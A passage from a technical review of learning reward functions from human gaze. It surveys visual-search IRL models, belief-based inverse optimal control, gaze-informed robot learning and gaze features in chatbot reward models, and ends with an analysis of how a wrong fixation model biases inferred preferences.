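The fixation likelihoods in earlier sections all start from a theory of why people look where they do. Some researchers have instead applied IRL to gaze itself, treating each fixation as an action and learning a reward function under which the recorded fixations were good choices. This requires no theory of looking in advance, but researchers must still interpret the learned reward.

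### Imitating people who search

*Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Predict Goal-directed Shifts of Attention* (Zelinsky, 2019) takes visual search as a first case because its goal, finding an object of a given kind, is simple. In *Predicting Goal-directed Attention Control Using Inverse-Reinforcement Learning*, Zelinsky, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 16,184 fixations by people looking for a microwave or a clock in photographs. They then tested it on 60 new people searching kitchen scenes that contained both objects. Half looked for the microwave and half for the clock, so the salience of the pictures could not explain any difference between the groups. In the examples they show, people tended to look along the counter-tops for a microwave and higher up the walls for a clock, and the model did the same.

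For *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) collected a much larger dataset, COCO-Search18. Ten people searched 6,202 photographs for 18 kinds of object and made about 300,000 fixations. The target was present in half the photographs, and the model used only the roughly 100,000 fixations made on those photographs up to the moment the person found the target.

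The state in this model is a stack of 134 maps, which show where each of 80 kinds of object and 54 kinds of background probably is. A neural network first makes the maps from a blurred copy of the photograph, which stands in for peripheral vision. After each fixation, the program replaces the part of each map around the fixated place with a version made from the sharp photograph:

B_(t+1) = M_t × H + (1 − M_t) × B_t

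Here B_t is the stack after t fixations, H is the stack from the sharp photograph, and M_t is 1 inside a circle around the latest fixation and 0 elsewhere. Yang and colleagues call the maps in B_t belief maps because they represent what a viewer could know about the scene so far. But the model does not calculate how much the viewer would learn from another fixation.

The learning algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains two networks against each other. The generator produces fixations. The discriminator receives state-fixation pairs, some from people and some from the generator, and estimates the probability D that each pair came from a person. The reward for a fixation is log D. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator to increase this reward, the discriminator trains on the new fixations, and the cycle repeats.

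The trained model took nearly as direct a route to the target as people did. The straight-line distance to the target was 0.826 of the distance its gaze travelled, compared with 0.862 for people. The model scored 0.422 on a measure of how well it reproduced the order of fixations, compared with 0.490 when one person's fixations were used to predict another's. A simple program that fixated wherever an object detector placed the target scored 0.414 without any training on gaze, so much of the predictable order in these fixations comes from where the target seems to be. The model had a clearer advantage in how quickly it found the target, and *COCO-Search18 fixation dataset for predicting goal-directed attention control* reports that the model predicted search efficiency far better than models trained on less of the gaze record.

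### What the search reward measures

The discriminator's objective shows what kind of reward this is. Suppose a pair of a state and a fixation occurs with frequency h in the human data and g in the generator's output. If the discriminator is as accurate as possible, and we ignore a term that Yang and colleagues added to speed up training, then

D = h / (h + g)

If people look at a place three times as often as the generator does, D is 0.75 and the reward is log 0.75, or −0.29. If they look there equally often, D is 0.5 and the reward is −0.69, so a generator that imitated people perfectly would make the reward the same everywhere. The reward measures how much more often people look at a place than the current generator does, so it depends partly on how far training has progressed.

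The learned reward maps still vary sensibly with the target. When the target was a computer mouse, the model assigned a high reward to looking at a laptop, and when the target was a television, it assigned a high reward to looking at the monitor in the same photograph instead. Looking at a bright stop sign had almost no reward during a search for a car, but a high reward when the stop sign was the target. The reward therefore reflects how useful a place is to look at when searching for a particular target, rather than how much the searchers like what is there.

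The search reward also seems to vary little from person to person. Yang and colleagues predicted each person's fixations with one model trained on the other nine people and another trained on that person alone, and found no significant difference in accuracy. This similarity is useful for predicting where a new person will search, but such close agreement among ten people would be surprising if the reward measured taste.

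Looking again at a place just searched is usually unhelpful, and people tend to avoid it. Yang and colleagues built this avoidance into their model by hand, setting the probability of another look to zero around every earlier fixation. In *Reward Modeling of Goal-directed Gaze Control*, a 2025 preprint that uses the same dataset, the reward itself changes during the search. According to its abstract, the learned reward explains this avoidance (inhibitory tagging), when people stop searching for an absent target, and how other objects guide their search. The abstract also reports that recent transformer models can imitate human scanpaths, but that their maps of where to look next hardly change from one fixation to the next.

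If people look at things to get information, we would expect the reward for looking at something to fall once they have looked at it. A shopper who reads the label on a jar of jam values the jam as much as before, but she has less to learn from looking at the label again. If the assistant used a search reward to measure her taste, it would conclude that she liked each jar less as soon as she had looked at it.

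### When finding an item means collecting it

Gaze should follow value more closely when people can collect each thing they find. In *Gazing at Rewards* (2024), Wang, Tan and colleagues had 15 people play a game with 90 to 120 small pictures on a grid. Between one and four kinds of picture were targets, and people memorised the targets and their point values before playing. Clicking on a target earned its points, and clicking on any other picture lost a point. A round ended after 30 seconds or 20 clicks. The pictures changed places every three seconds so that people couldn't work through them from left to right.

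When the four types of target were worth 2, 4, 8 and 16 points and were equally common, people earned about 87 per cent of what a perfect player could have earned. They clicked on 16-point targets more often, and 2-point targets less often, than the targets' shares of the display would predict. They also tended to look at more valuable areas. The targets within 1.5 degrees of a fixation had an average reward of 3.30, compared with 2.75 around randomly placed fixations.

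This comparison exaggerates the influence of points on gaze, because people look at targets more than at other pictures or empty squares. When every target was worth the same, the average was still 1.28 around people's fixations and 0.84 around random ones, which is a proportionally larger difference. Wang and colleagues also report that people looked longer at more valuable targets, for example 344 milliseconds at those worth 16 points and 309 at those worth 2. The supplement to *Gazing at Rewards* calls the differences significant but gives p-values of 0.13 and 0.12, which would not usually count as significant. The clicks are better evidence that people preferred the valuable targets.

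There is still good reason to expect value to guide gaze in this game. Players can click on a target as soon as they see it, so looking at a place that holds a target worth v points with probability p is worth roughly p × v, minus the time the look takes. In the search for a clock, every success is worth the same, so only p matters. A shopper picking the ripest peaches out of a crate is in much the same position as the players, and the assistant could learn more about her tastes from where she looks in the crate than from where she looks when searching for a particular jar.

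Even then, the learner would have to account for how common each kind of target was. In another version of the game, targets worth 2, 4, 8 and 16 points made up 53, 27, 13 and 7 per cent of the total. Multiplying points by share gives 1.06, 1.08, 1.04 and 1.12. If people divided their looks in proportion to these products, each kind of target would receive about the same number of looks, and a learner that ignored how common the targets were would assign all four kinds the same value.

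Wang and colleagues specified the points for their own model and trained it to earn as many as possible, so it solves the forward problem. They did not test whether a learner could recover the points from gaze. An IRL study would have to hide the points from the learner and infer them from the recordings.

### Giving the observed person beliefs

The search models all combine everything that makes a place worth looking at into a single reward. To separate what a person wants from what she needs to find out, a learner can model her as acting on uncertain beliefs. The usual framework is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the person receives only noisy observations of the state. The learner then looks for the reward function that would lead someone with such beliefs to behave as she did.

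Choi and Kim introduced a method for discrete states and actions in *Inverse reinforcement learning in partially observable environments* (2011). Kwon and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to continuous states with inverse rational control. They trained one policy network to cover every combination of parameters, so the learner does not have to solve the decision problem again for each candidate reward function. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023), Straub, Koeppl and colleagues point out that this method requires a record of the person's control signals and assumes that her policy is deterministic.

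In *Inverse Active Sensing*, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020) focus on people who gather evidence and then commit to a decision. They list fixations as one way of gathering evidence, along with medical tests and job interviews. In their model, a person incurs penalties for making a wrong decision, for missing a deadline, and for each piece of evidence she gathers. At each point she chooses whether to gather more evidence or decide, using a softmax with inverse temperature ρ that favours steps with a low Q, the total penalty she can expect after that step.

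For example, suppose a shopper who has to avoid nuts gives a weight of 0.75 to the mistake of buying a jar that contains them and 0.25 to rejecting a safe one. If she has to decide immediately, she should buy the jar only if the probability that it contains nuts is below 0.25. With equal weights, the limit would be 0.5. If she keeps reading the ingredients when she is already fairly sure the jar is safe, she may therefore be revealing how much she would mind being wrong.

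The learner infers the weights and ρ together, using a random walk through possible values much like the one in basic Bayesian IRL. Q can come from a strategy that is optimal, one that looks a single step ahead, or one that maximises information. With gaze data, these options would let researchers compare the value-of-information model directly with the uncertainty model. Jarrett and van der Schaar tried the method on 300 simulated episodes of testing before surgery, in which the two kinds of error had weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The posterior peaked near the true weights.

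The weights can be harder to interpret when a person does not act optimally. In another simulation, the agent looked only one step ahead and needed less certainty before reaching one of two diagnoses. Jarrett and van der Schaar analysed it as if it were optimal, so this lower threshold appeared in the weights as a greater concern about missing that diagnosis. They present such weights as describing what someone effectively prioritises, whatever her actual reasoning.

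A more basic obstacle to using this learner on gaze data is that it requires the result of each test as well as the person's decision to order it. Hospitals record test results, but an eye tracker does not record what the shopper read.

### Inferring costs and eyesight from movement

Straub and colleagues' method does not need test results. It uses only a record of the state over time, such as the position of a hand, to infer what the person was trying to do and how well she could perceive. It does not require data on what she observed or which commands she sent to her muscles.

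In the reaching task, the unknown quantities are the cost of effort, the cost of arriving too fast, the noise in the person's movements and the noise in her perception. The learner starts with a guess for all four. It then approximates how someone with those values would act by treating the arm's motion as linear near the recorded path. This gives one rule for how she moves given what she believes and another for how she updates her belief after each observation. The learner then steps through the recording, keeping a Gaussian distribution over what she believed at each moment.

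Suppose the shopper's hand is 10 centimetres from a jar, and the first rule is that she covers half the distance she believes remains. The learner's current estimate of her belief has a mean of 10 centimetres and a standard deviation of 2. Noise in her movement has a standard deviation of 1. The learner therefore predicts that her hand will next be 5 centimetres away, with a variance of 0.5² × 2² + 1² = 2. In the recording, the hand is 4 centimetres away. The predicted density at 4 is 0.22, which becomes one factor in the likelihood.

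The learner also revises its estimate of what she believed. She moved further than expected, so she probably thought the jar was further away than it was. The estimate of her belief rises from 10 to 11, and its standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.4. The learner then allows for what she might have observed since, predicts the next position, and repeats these steps until the movement ends. This averages over all the observations she could have received, and the Gaussian assumption makes it possible in a single pass.

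If the learner had assumed that her perception was sharper, with a standard deviation of 1 for her belief, the first factor would have been 0.24 instead of 0.22. One movement barely distinguishes the two assumptions, but the product over many movements can differ enough to do so. An optimiser then adjusts all the unknown quantities to maximise that product.

To test recovery, Straub and colleagues simulated agents with 100 sets of parameters in each of four tasks, with 50 recordings per set. They compared their method with a standard form of IRL that does not model the agent's limited perception. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value, so 0.11 means a typical estimate was wrong by 11 per cent.

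| Task | Method with beliefs | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Navigating to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The standard method also had to use estimated control signals, which explains some of its errors. But in the reaching task, it estimated the noise poorly even when Straub and colleagues gave it the true signals.

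A further test comes closer to the problem of the unfamiliar jar. A simulated agent has to reach a target in a room with one light, and it senses its own position less accurately the further it is from the light. The standard deviation of the sensing noise is σ times the horizontal distance from the light. With σ = 0.2, the noise is 1 unit at a distance of 5 and 0.2 at a distance of 1. The agent therefore goes to the light first, to find out where it is, and then to the target. An observer might think that it liked the light, so Straub and colleagues included a term for this in the running cost:

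0.5 × u² + c × (distance from light)²

where u is the agent's effort. If c is above zero, the agent wants to be near the light for its own sake. They simulated 100 journeys with c = 0. Both methods found the target, and the method with beliefs recovered values close to the true σ and c. The standard method got σ wrong and inferred that the agent wanted to be in the part of the room near the light.

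### From simulated agents to eye recordings

None of these tests used eye recordings. The simulated agents followed the same kind of model the learner assumed, which is the easiest case for recovery. Of the earlier work Straub and colleagues list, a 2016 paper by Schmitt and colleagues on how people switch attention seems closest to gaze, but its method is limited to linear systems.

The light resembles the fovea in some ways, since visual detail also gets worse with distance from the centre of gaze. But a searcher's beliefs often don't fit a Gaussian. If the shopper thinks the mustard is on either the top shelf or the bottom one, her belief has two peaks, and a Gaussian would be centred on the middle shelf, where she doesn't expect to find it. Straub and colleagues warn that their method will probably be inaccurate for such beliefs and suggest replacing the Gaussian with a large set of sample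 beliefs. Another limitation is that the agent's movements in their model depend on the mean of its belief and not on its current spread. In the uncertainty model of gaze, the spread determines the next look, so a version for eye movements would need a policy that takes it into account.

The method also assumes that small changes in belief produce small changes in movement, but a choice among jars is a choice among separate options. The neural network that Russek and colleagues trained on simulated fixations does not require this assumption, though researchers still have to choose the model that generates the fixations.

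## Reward learners that take gaze as input

Several working systems already learn from human gaze, and each depends on an assumption about why people look where they do. This assumption is usually implicit in a penalty term, a set of extra inputs or a training target, and few designers write it down as a fixation likelihood.

### A penalty for disagreeing with gaze

Saran and colleagues made their assumption explicit when they added gaze to Bayesian IRL. They recruited 20 people for the ladle experiment and excluded four from this task, mainly because the eye tracker lost or garbled their data. Each remaining person followed both instructions in two kinds of demonstration. In the video demonstrations, people placed the ladle themselves while the robot's camera recorded them. In the hand-guided demonstrations, they moved the robot's arm while it held the ladle.

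The reward for putting the ladle at position x is a sum of smooth bumps, with one bump at the centre of each object and four around it:

R(x) = Σ_ij w_ij exp(−‖x − c_ij‖² / σ_i²)

Here c_ij is the centre of bump j of object i, w_ij is its weight, and σ_i sets the width of object i's bumps. "Right of the bowl" corresponds to a weight of 0.5 on each of the two bumps to the right of the bowl. A bump to the left of the plate covers much the same space between the two objects.

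Gaze replaces the usual prior P(R) with a term that depends on looking time:

P(R | gaze) = −Σ_ij I_ij × f_i / f_j

f_i is the time spent fixating object i, and w_i is the sum of its five weights. I_ij is 1 if the person looked longer at object i than at object j but the reward function gives i the smaller weight, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone looks at the bowl for six seconds and the plate for two. A reward function that gives the plate more weight scores −3, and one that gives the bowl more weight scores 0. These scores can't be probabilities, and if the learner multiplied the likelihood by them, it would give zero to the reward functions that agree with the gaze. Saran and colleagues say the term is meant to downweight reward functions that disagree with looking times, so it makes sense only as a penalty, for example one added to the log posterior. The penalty of 3 would then favour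 the reward function that gives the bowl more weight by about 20 to 1.

This is a crude version of the value model, written as a prior that favours reward functions giving more weight to whatever people looked at longer. Only the ranking of the weights matters, so a reward function with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 avoids the penalty just as one with weights of 1 and 0 does. The ratio f_i/f_j is always above 1 when the penalty applies, so the prior would favour one object by nearly 3 to 1 even if the looking times were 2.1 and 2.0 seconds. If the person never looks at the plate, the ratio is undefined.

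Saran and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. They measured policy loss, which is how much worse the robot's chosen placement is than the best one, as scored by the reward function that matches the instruction. With five demonstrations, adding gaze reduced the loss by 67.4 per cent for video demonstrations and 53.7 per cent for hand-guided ones.

Each figure averages two instructions with very different results. With video, adding gaze lowered the loss from 0.678 to 0.046 when the instruction named the bowl, but only from 0.036 to 0.021 when it named the plate. Without gaze, the learner apparently chose the plate for both instructions, so gaze helped mostly by correcting the error when the instruction named the bowl.

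People putting a ladle beside a bowl need to know exactly where the bowl is, so they would look at it even if looking had nothing to do with value. Saran and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people moving blocks looked at the places that supplied the information they needed. In the ladle task, the object that defines the goal is also the one whose position matters most, so the value model and the task-priority model both predict longer looks at it.

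The two models would give different results if the table held something to avoid. Suppose a fragile glass stands near the gap, and the person looks at it for four seconds and at the bowl for two. The penalty then applies to every reward function that gives the bowl more weight than the glass, including the correct one, so the robot might learn to put the ladle next to the glass.

### The same goal with different tools

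If looking time measured only what people want, it should not depend on the tool they use to get it. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (*Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, 2026) asked 16 people to pick up a fork or spoon and put it in a cup or on a knife rest. Eight used their bare hands and three devices that imitate a robot's arm or gripper. The other eight always used their own hands but sometimes saw the scene through a headset. For each attempt, they checked whether the person's gaze was closer on average to the object the person had to reach or to the hand or gripper.

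People operated one device, a remote-controlled robot, by moving one arm that a second arm copied. Gaze was closer to the object in fewer attempts with this robot than with bare hands, both when people picked things up and when they put them down. Gaze also shifted towards the hand when a headset showed the scene from above instead of from the ordinary first-person view. Ishida and colleagues suggest that people watched the remote gripper because they could not feel where it was. In terms of the task-priority model, their uncertainty about the gripper had grown while their goal stayed the same. Telling people to look at the objects moved their gaze towards the objects.

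The difference affected robots that learned from this gaze. Ishida and colleagues trained one program per device to predict where people would look, then trained robots on images that stayed intact near the predicted gaze and faded into fractal patterns further away. All the robots learned from the same demonstrations with the remote-controlled arm. A robot trained without gaze picked up the fork in 7 of 16 trials, compared with 12 for one trained with gaze from people using their bare hands and 0 for one trained with gaze from people using the remote-controlled arm. With distracting objects on the table, the numbers were 3, 11 and 0. Prediction errors may explain part of the failure, since gaze that moves between several things is harder to predict.

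Gaze recorded during remote control can still be useful. For Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, 20 people operated a robot while watching its camera feed on a screen with an eye tracker. During training, the robot's neural network incurred a penalty for directing its attention differently from the person:

loss = action loss + λ × D_KL(human gaze ‖ network's attention)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets how much weight the match with gaze gets. On six tasks, the robot succeeded in 59.5 per cent of trials without gaze, 73.5 per cent with λ = 0.001, 58.0 per cent with λ = 0.01 and 38.0 per cent with λ = 10. Gaze therefore helped when it had a small weight and did harm when the network had to follow it closely. Ishida and colleagues' method was closer to the second case, because it changed the image wherever people were not expected to look.

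Pani and colleagues also tested whether any other guidance for the network's attention would work as well as recorded gaze. Success was 49.5 per cent when the targets covered the whole image evenly and 55.5 per cent when they concentrated on the centre, both worse than with no guidance. Targets from an existing program that estimates where people look raised success to 67.2 per cent. Recorded gaze did better than all of these, but the program's estimates achieved more than half of the same improvement without any recording of the operators' eyes.

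Neither of these robot systems infers a reward function. Both rely only on the assumption that the places people look at matter for the next action, which holds for obstacles as well as goals. This assumption is safer than Saran and colleagues', but it also means that the systems' success can't support the value model.

### Reading times that nobody recorded

Companies that build chatbots often train a reward model, which scores each response by how much people are likely to prefer it. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the one an annotator preferred. They assume that annotators choose between the two responses by the softmax rule from Bayesian IRL, with c = 1.

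In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) added gaze features to such a model and called the system GazeReward. They generated these features with two existing programs trained on recordings of other people reading English, rather than recording the annotators' eyes. One program predicts the total time a reader would spend on each token (a word or part of a word). The other predicts five measures, including the number of fixations and the proportion of readers who would fixate the word. A small neural network turns these predictions into extra inputs for the reward model.

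Adding gaze features improved accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. On OASST1, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, accuracy rose from 65.9 to as much as 70.2 per cent with one version of the language model Llama 3, and from 65.5 to as much as 71.5 per cent with another. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the largest gain was from 53.3 to 62.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. These test sets are small, with 416 and 364 pairs. The main experiments compare the reward model with and without gaze features, but they do not test meaningless numbers passed through the same extra network. The additional trainable layers might therefore explain some of the improvement.

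Later systems have also used predicted gaze. *Enhancing RLHF with human gaze modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) reports more efficient training with no loss of performance, according to *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

Gaze features that a program predicts from the text contain no information about a particular annotator. If f(text) stands for the predicted features of both responses, then

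P(first preferred | text, f(text)) = P(first preferred | text)

because anyone who has the text and the program can work out the features. For example, two annotators might disagree about a pair because one likes short answers and the other likes detail. Their real eye movements might differ, but the predicted reading times are the same for both.

The predictions can still help a reward model in practice. A model trained on about 6,500 pairs will not extract everything useful from the text, and a program trained on human reading may help it identify words that matter. The benefit then comes from information about how people read in general, not from observing the person whose preferences the model is supposed to learn.

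### What a long reading time indicates

Even recorded reading times would be hard to interpret as liking, because readers generally spend longer on words that are long, rare or hard to predict from the preceding text. Psycholinguists measure how unpredictable a word is by its surprisal, the −log p from the infant studies. A word with a probability of 1/64 in its context will usually take longer to read than one with a probability of 1/2.

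In models of reading, these delays come from the work of recognising words. In E-Z Reader, which Lee and colleagues describe, attention moves to the next word as the reader makes progress with the current one, so a difficult word holds attention longer. Lee and colleagues also use a version of OB1-reader by Lopes Rego, Snell and Meeter (2024), who report in their title that language models outperform cloze predictability (how often people guess the next word correctly) in a model of reading. If a language model's word probabilities help to predict reading, then predicted reading times partly duplicate information that a reward model built from a language model could already calculate.

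Text that slows people down can make a response better or worse. A reader may slow down at "water boils at 40 degrees" because it is false, or at the exact name of a drug because it is unfamiliar, even though the name may be just what she asked for. A fixed rule that longer reading means more liking would be wrong about the false claim, and the opposite rule could be wrong about the drug name.

GazeReward's network learns from the annotators' labels how to use the reading times, rather than following a fixed rule of either kind. It can treat the same reading time differently depending on the word. Reading times could therefore improve its accuracy even if people generally spent longer on the responses they liked less.

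Lee and colleagues changed how the system represents reading times. Readers of English take in about 3 or 4 letters to the left of where they are looking and 14 or 15 to the right. To imitate this, the researchers spread each token's predicted reading time T_j over its neighbours:

g_i = Σ_j T_j × k_ji, where k_ji ∝ exp[−(i − j)² / (2σ²)]

The system learns one value of σ for tokens to the left and another for tokens to the right. On OASST1, accuracy rose from 68.38 to 74.73 per cent when the gaze features came before the text, but only from 70.30 to 71.89 per cent when they were added to it. Both baselines already include predicted gaze, so these are gains over a different use of gaze. The paper gives no figure for text alone.

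The shares k_ji that each token gives out add up to 1, so spreading leaves the total predicted reading time of a response unchanged. If the reward model had used only the fact that people prefer the response they read for longer, spreading would have made no difference. The improvement must have come from the pattern of times within the response, or from making the network easier to train. Some evidence favours easier training. In the setting with the large gain, the standard deviation across six training runs fell from 3.88 to 1.55 points, so poor runs became less common.

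The resemblance to human vision seems to matter less. With the other version of Llama 3, spreading reading times equally in both directions gave 74.19 per cent and spreading them unequally gave 74.81, a difference well within the variation between runs. On HelpSteer2, the system learned to spread reading times further to the left than to the right, the opposite of what English readers do.

### Recorded gaze during comparisons

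*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) recorded real gaze while people made the kind of judgement that reward models learn from. Thirty people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images with the prompt that produced them, chose the better image and rated their confidence. The image they looked at last predicted their choice 76 per cent of the time. A program given all 23 gaze measures predicted it no better, at 75.1 per cent.

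A reward learner already observes the choice, so a last fixation that merely reflects that choice adds no information. To test whether the rest of the gaze record was informative, Papadopoulos and colleagues removed the location of the last fixation. The program then predicted the chosen image correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, which they take as a sign that gaze favours that image throughout the trial.

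The remaining measures, however, still covered the whole trial. People split their gaze evenly between the images until about a second before the key press, then shifted it towards the chosen one until that image received about 80 per cent. If the shift was steady and people looked only at the images, the chosen image would have gained about 0.3 seconds over the other in that final second. If they looked at the images only 40 per cent of the time, as they did over the whole trial, the gain would have been 0.12 seconds. The average difference over entire trials was only 0.17 seconds, so most or all of it could have arisen in the last second, when people may already have decided. Discarding that second would give a better idea of what the earlier looks reveal.

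Gaze may also help a program estimate how confident a person is in a choice. People switched between the images 0.38 times a second when they reported low confidence and 0.31 times a second when they reported high confidence. A program that used the number of switches to separate high-confidence choices from the rest was right 66.1 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent using response time alone and 55.0 per cent for always guessing the more common category.

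A reward learner could use these switches to set the inverse temperature c separately for each choice. If a choice raised the probability for the chosen option from 0.5 to 0.73 with c = 1, it would raise it only to 0.60 with c = 0.4, which the learner might set when switching is frequent. Much like the uncertainty model, this approach assumes that people look back and forth when they are unsure, and it doesn't require them to look longer at what they like. Papadopoulos and colleagues leave its use in training to future work.

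### Shuffled gaze and no gaze

To test whether gaze helps because it belongs to a particular example, an experimenter can give each example the gaze recorded for another. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*. They recorded the gaze of 58 people over 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects and searching pictures. A large AI model then wrote out reasoning for each problem, tying each step to a point in the image, and a smaller model learned to imitate that reasoning.

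The researchers varied whether the large model wrote a step for every fixation, used only a selection of them, or treated them as a flexible prior, ignoring some and adding points of its own. They also measured how well the smaller model's points predicted where people looked in new problems. An even spread over the image scores 0 bits per fixation on this measure, and predicting half of the human data from the other half scores 1.97. In a second stage, they trained the smaller model with rewards for correct answers and no gaze data.

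| Use of gaze | Accuracy after imitation (%) | Match with human gaze after imitation (bits) | Accuracy after practice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 |
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 |
| Every fixation, shuffled between examples | 55.8 | 0.01 | not tested |
| Selected fixations only | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 |
| Flexible prior | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 |

Shuffling destroyed the match with human gaze but had almost no effect on accuracy. So a model that had to explain every fixation gained almost no accuracy from having the right person's fixations for the right picture, and it did much worse than a model without gaze. Sarch and colleagues note that people look at some things only to reject them, and look back at others because their memory is limited. Copying those looks is less useful for a computer model.

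Gaze helped most as a flexible prior, but its advantage over no gaze was only 1.1 percentage points and disappeared after practice. The model's reasoning was still better with gaze. The points it cited were on or near the right object 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.8 per cent without gaze.

Sarch and colleagues shuffled the fixations only in the version that used all of them, so it is hard to know how much of the flexible prior's 1.1 points came from the fixations themselves and how much from giving the large model any list of places to consider. The large model also wrote its reasoning in three stages for the every-fixation and selected-fixation versions but in one stage for the flexible prior, which may explain part of the gap between them. The comparison between the flexible prior and no gaze is fairer because both used one stage.

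These problems have correct answers, so the study concerns what people need to know rather than what they want. But the same control would be easy to run on GazeReward, by giving each response the predicted reading times of another response of similar length. If accuracy stayed at 70 per cent, the reading times would not explain the gain.

### What a gain in accuracy establishes

If a system performs better with recorded gaze than with shuffled gaze, gaze carries information about the label that the other inputs lack. This doesn't show that people look at what they value, because a flexible network will exploit any reliable association between looking and choosing. Suppose people look longer at the option they choose in 60 per cent of trials. A program that always picks the longer-viewed option will be right 60 per cent of the time, whether people looked longer because they liked the option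 or because they had already chosen it.

The reason matters when the system is used in a new situation. If people looked last at whatever they had picked, a network trained on ordinary choices would mistake the worse image for the preferred one when the task was to pick the worse of two. A network trained on pairs of equally familiar products would not learn that people study unfamiliar ones for longer. It could be very accurate on its test set and still recommend the new jam to the shopper because she spent four seconds reading the label.

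Tests of a reward learner should also check whether gaze reveals anything about the individual annotator. Shuffling gaze between different pairs of responses can't show this, because it removes information about the pair and the person together. A better control would swap gaze between two annotators who judged the same pair. If accuracy stayed the same, the system would be learning which parts of the responses attract readers in general. The swap would have no effect on a system that uses predicted gaze, because the prediction would be the same for both annotators.

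Saran and colleagues knew the correct reward function and checked the robot's placements in new arrangements, which is a stricter test than measuring accuracy on held-out labels. Their results show that in this task the longer-viewed object was usually the right one. To find out why, an experimenter could fix the bowl in place and add a slot beside it that guides the ladle in by touch. The bowl would still define the goal, but people would no longer need to see exactly where it was. If they still looked at it longer than at the plate, that would support the value model. If the difference disappeared, people in the original experiment were probably looking at the bowl to see where it was.

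## How a wrong model of looking biases the inferred reward

When a learner has an explicit fixation likelihood, we can calculate how much an error in it distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the shopper's gaze follows the mixture of value and uncertainty, but the assistant uses the value model. To keep the algebra short, also suppose that her estimate of each jar's value equals its true value to her, r, and that her uncertainty, s, stays constant while she looks.

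### The size of the error

She looks at jar i with a probability proportional to exp(b_v r_i + b_u s_i). The assistant assumes that this probability is proportional to exp(b_v r̂_i), and searches for the rewards r̂ that best reproduce her looks. Two softmaxes give the same probabilities only when their scores differ by a constant, so with unlimited looks

b_v r̂_i = b_v r_i + b_u s_i + constant

and dividing by b_v gives

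r̂_i = r_i + (b_u/b_v) s_i + constant

The constant is the same for every jar, so it does not affect the ranking. The ratio b_u/b_v is the amount of reward that draws her gaze as strongly as one unit of uncertainty.

The true rewards of the usual jam, the new flavour and the pickle are 5, 4 and 1. If b_v = 1 and b_u = 2, the assistant infers 5.4, 6 and 5, which ranks the new flavour first and makes the pickle almost as good as her usual jam. Its model still predicts exactly how often she looks at each jar, so checking the fit to her gaze would not reveal the mistake.

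Many reward learners describe items by features, such as price or sugar content, and learn a weight for each feature, so that r_i = w · x_i. At the best-fitting weights, the average features of the items she looks at match the average that the model predicts. If the omitted effect of uncertainty is small, this condition is the same as in a least-squares regression, and it gives

ŵ ≈ w + (b_u/b_v) × a

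where a holds the coefficients from regressing uncertainty on the features, with each item weighted by how often she looks at it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose every organic jar on the shelf is new to her, with an uncertainty of 1.0, and every other jar has an uncertainty of 0.2. Then a is 0.8 for "organic", and the assistant overestimates how much she values organic food by 1.6. If sugar content has nothing to do with how well she knows a jar, the assistant gets its weight about right.

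The mistake also spreads to other products through shared features. The assistant would add 1.6 to its estimate for every organic product in the catalogue, including those she has never looked at and those she has eaten for years.

### Ten looks at two jars

The same error appears in a short gaze record. Jar A is familiar, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and jar B is unfamiliar, with an uncertainty of 1.0. The assistant starts with equal probabilities that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1. The woman it is watching looks at the jars ten times, seven of them at B. For simplicity, we assume the looks are independent.

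| Model | Chance of a look at B if A is better | Chance of a look at B if B is better | Probability that B is better after the ten looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, b_v = 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Uncertainty, b_u = 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Mixture, b_v = 1, b_u = 2 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

Under the value model, each look at B multiplies the odds in favour of B by e, and each look at A divides them by e. Seven looks at B and three at A therefore multiply the odds by e⁴, or about 55. Under the mixture, the same looks multiply the odds by (0.93/0.65)⁷ × (0.07/0.35)³, or about 0.1.

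Seven looks out of ten at B count against B because that is fewer than we would expect if she liked the jars equally. Uncertainty alone would lead her to direct 83 per cent of her looks there. The mixture's probability would be 0.42 with eight looks at B and 0.84 with nine.

With the value model, more looks make the assistant more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose A is better by 1 and her gaze follows the mixture, so that 65 per cent of her looks go to B. The assistant's estimate of how much better B is settles at −1 + 2 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is 1.6 above the true value of −1. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.2 after 100 looks and about 0.02 after 10,000.

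Bayesian learning generally behaves this way when the model is wrong. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that the posterior concentrates near the points in the model closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Those points predict the data best, but they need not contain the right reward. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), credible regions from a wrong model can contain the true value much less often than their stated probability, even when the model allows the learner to identify that value.

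### If people do look at what they like

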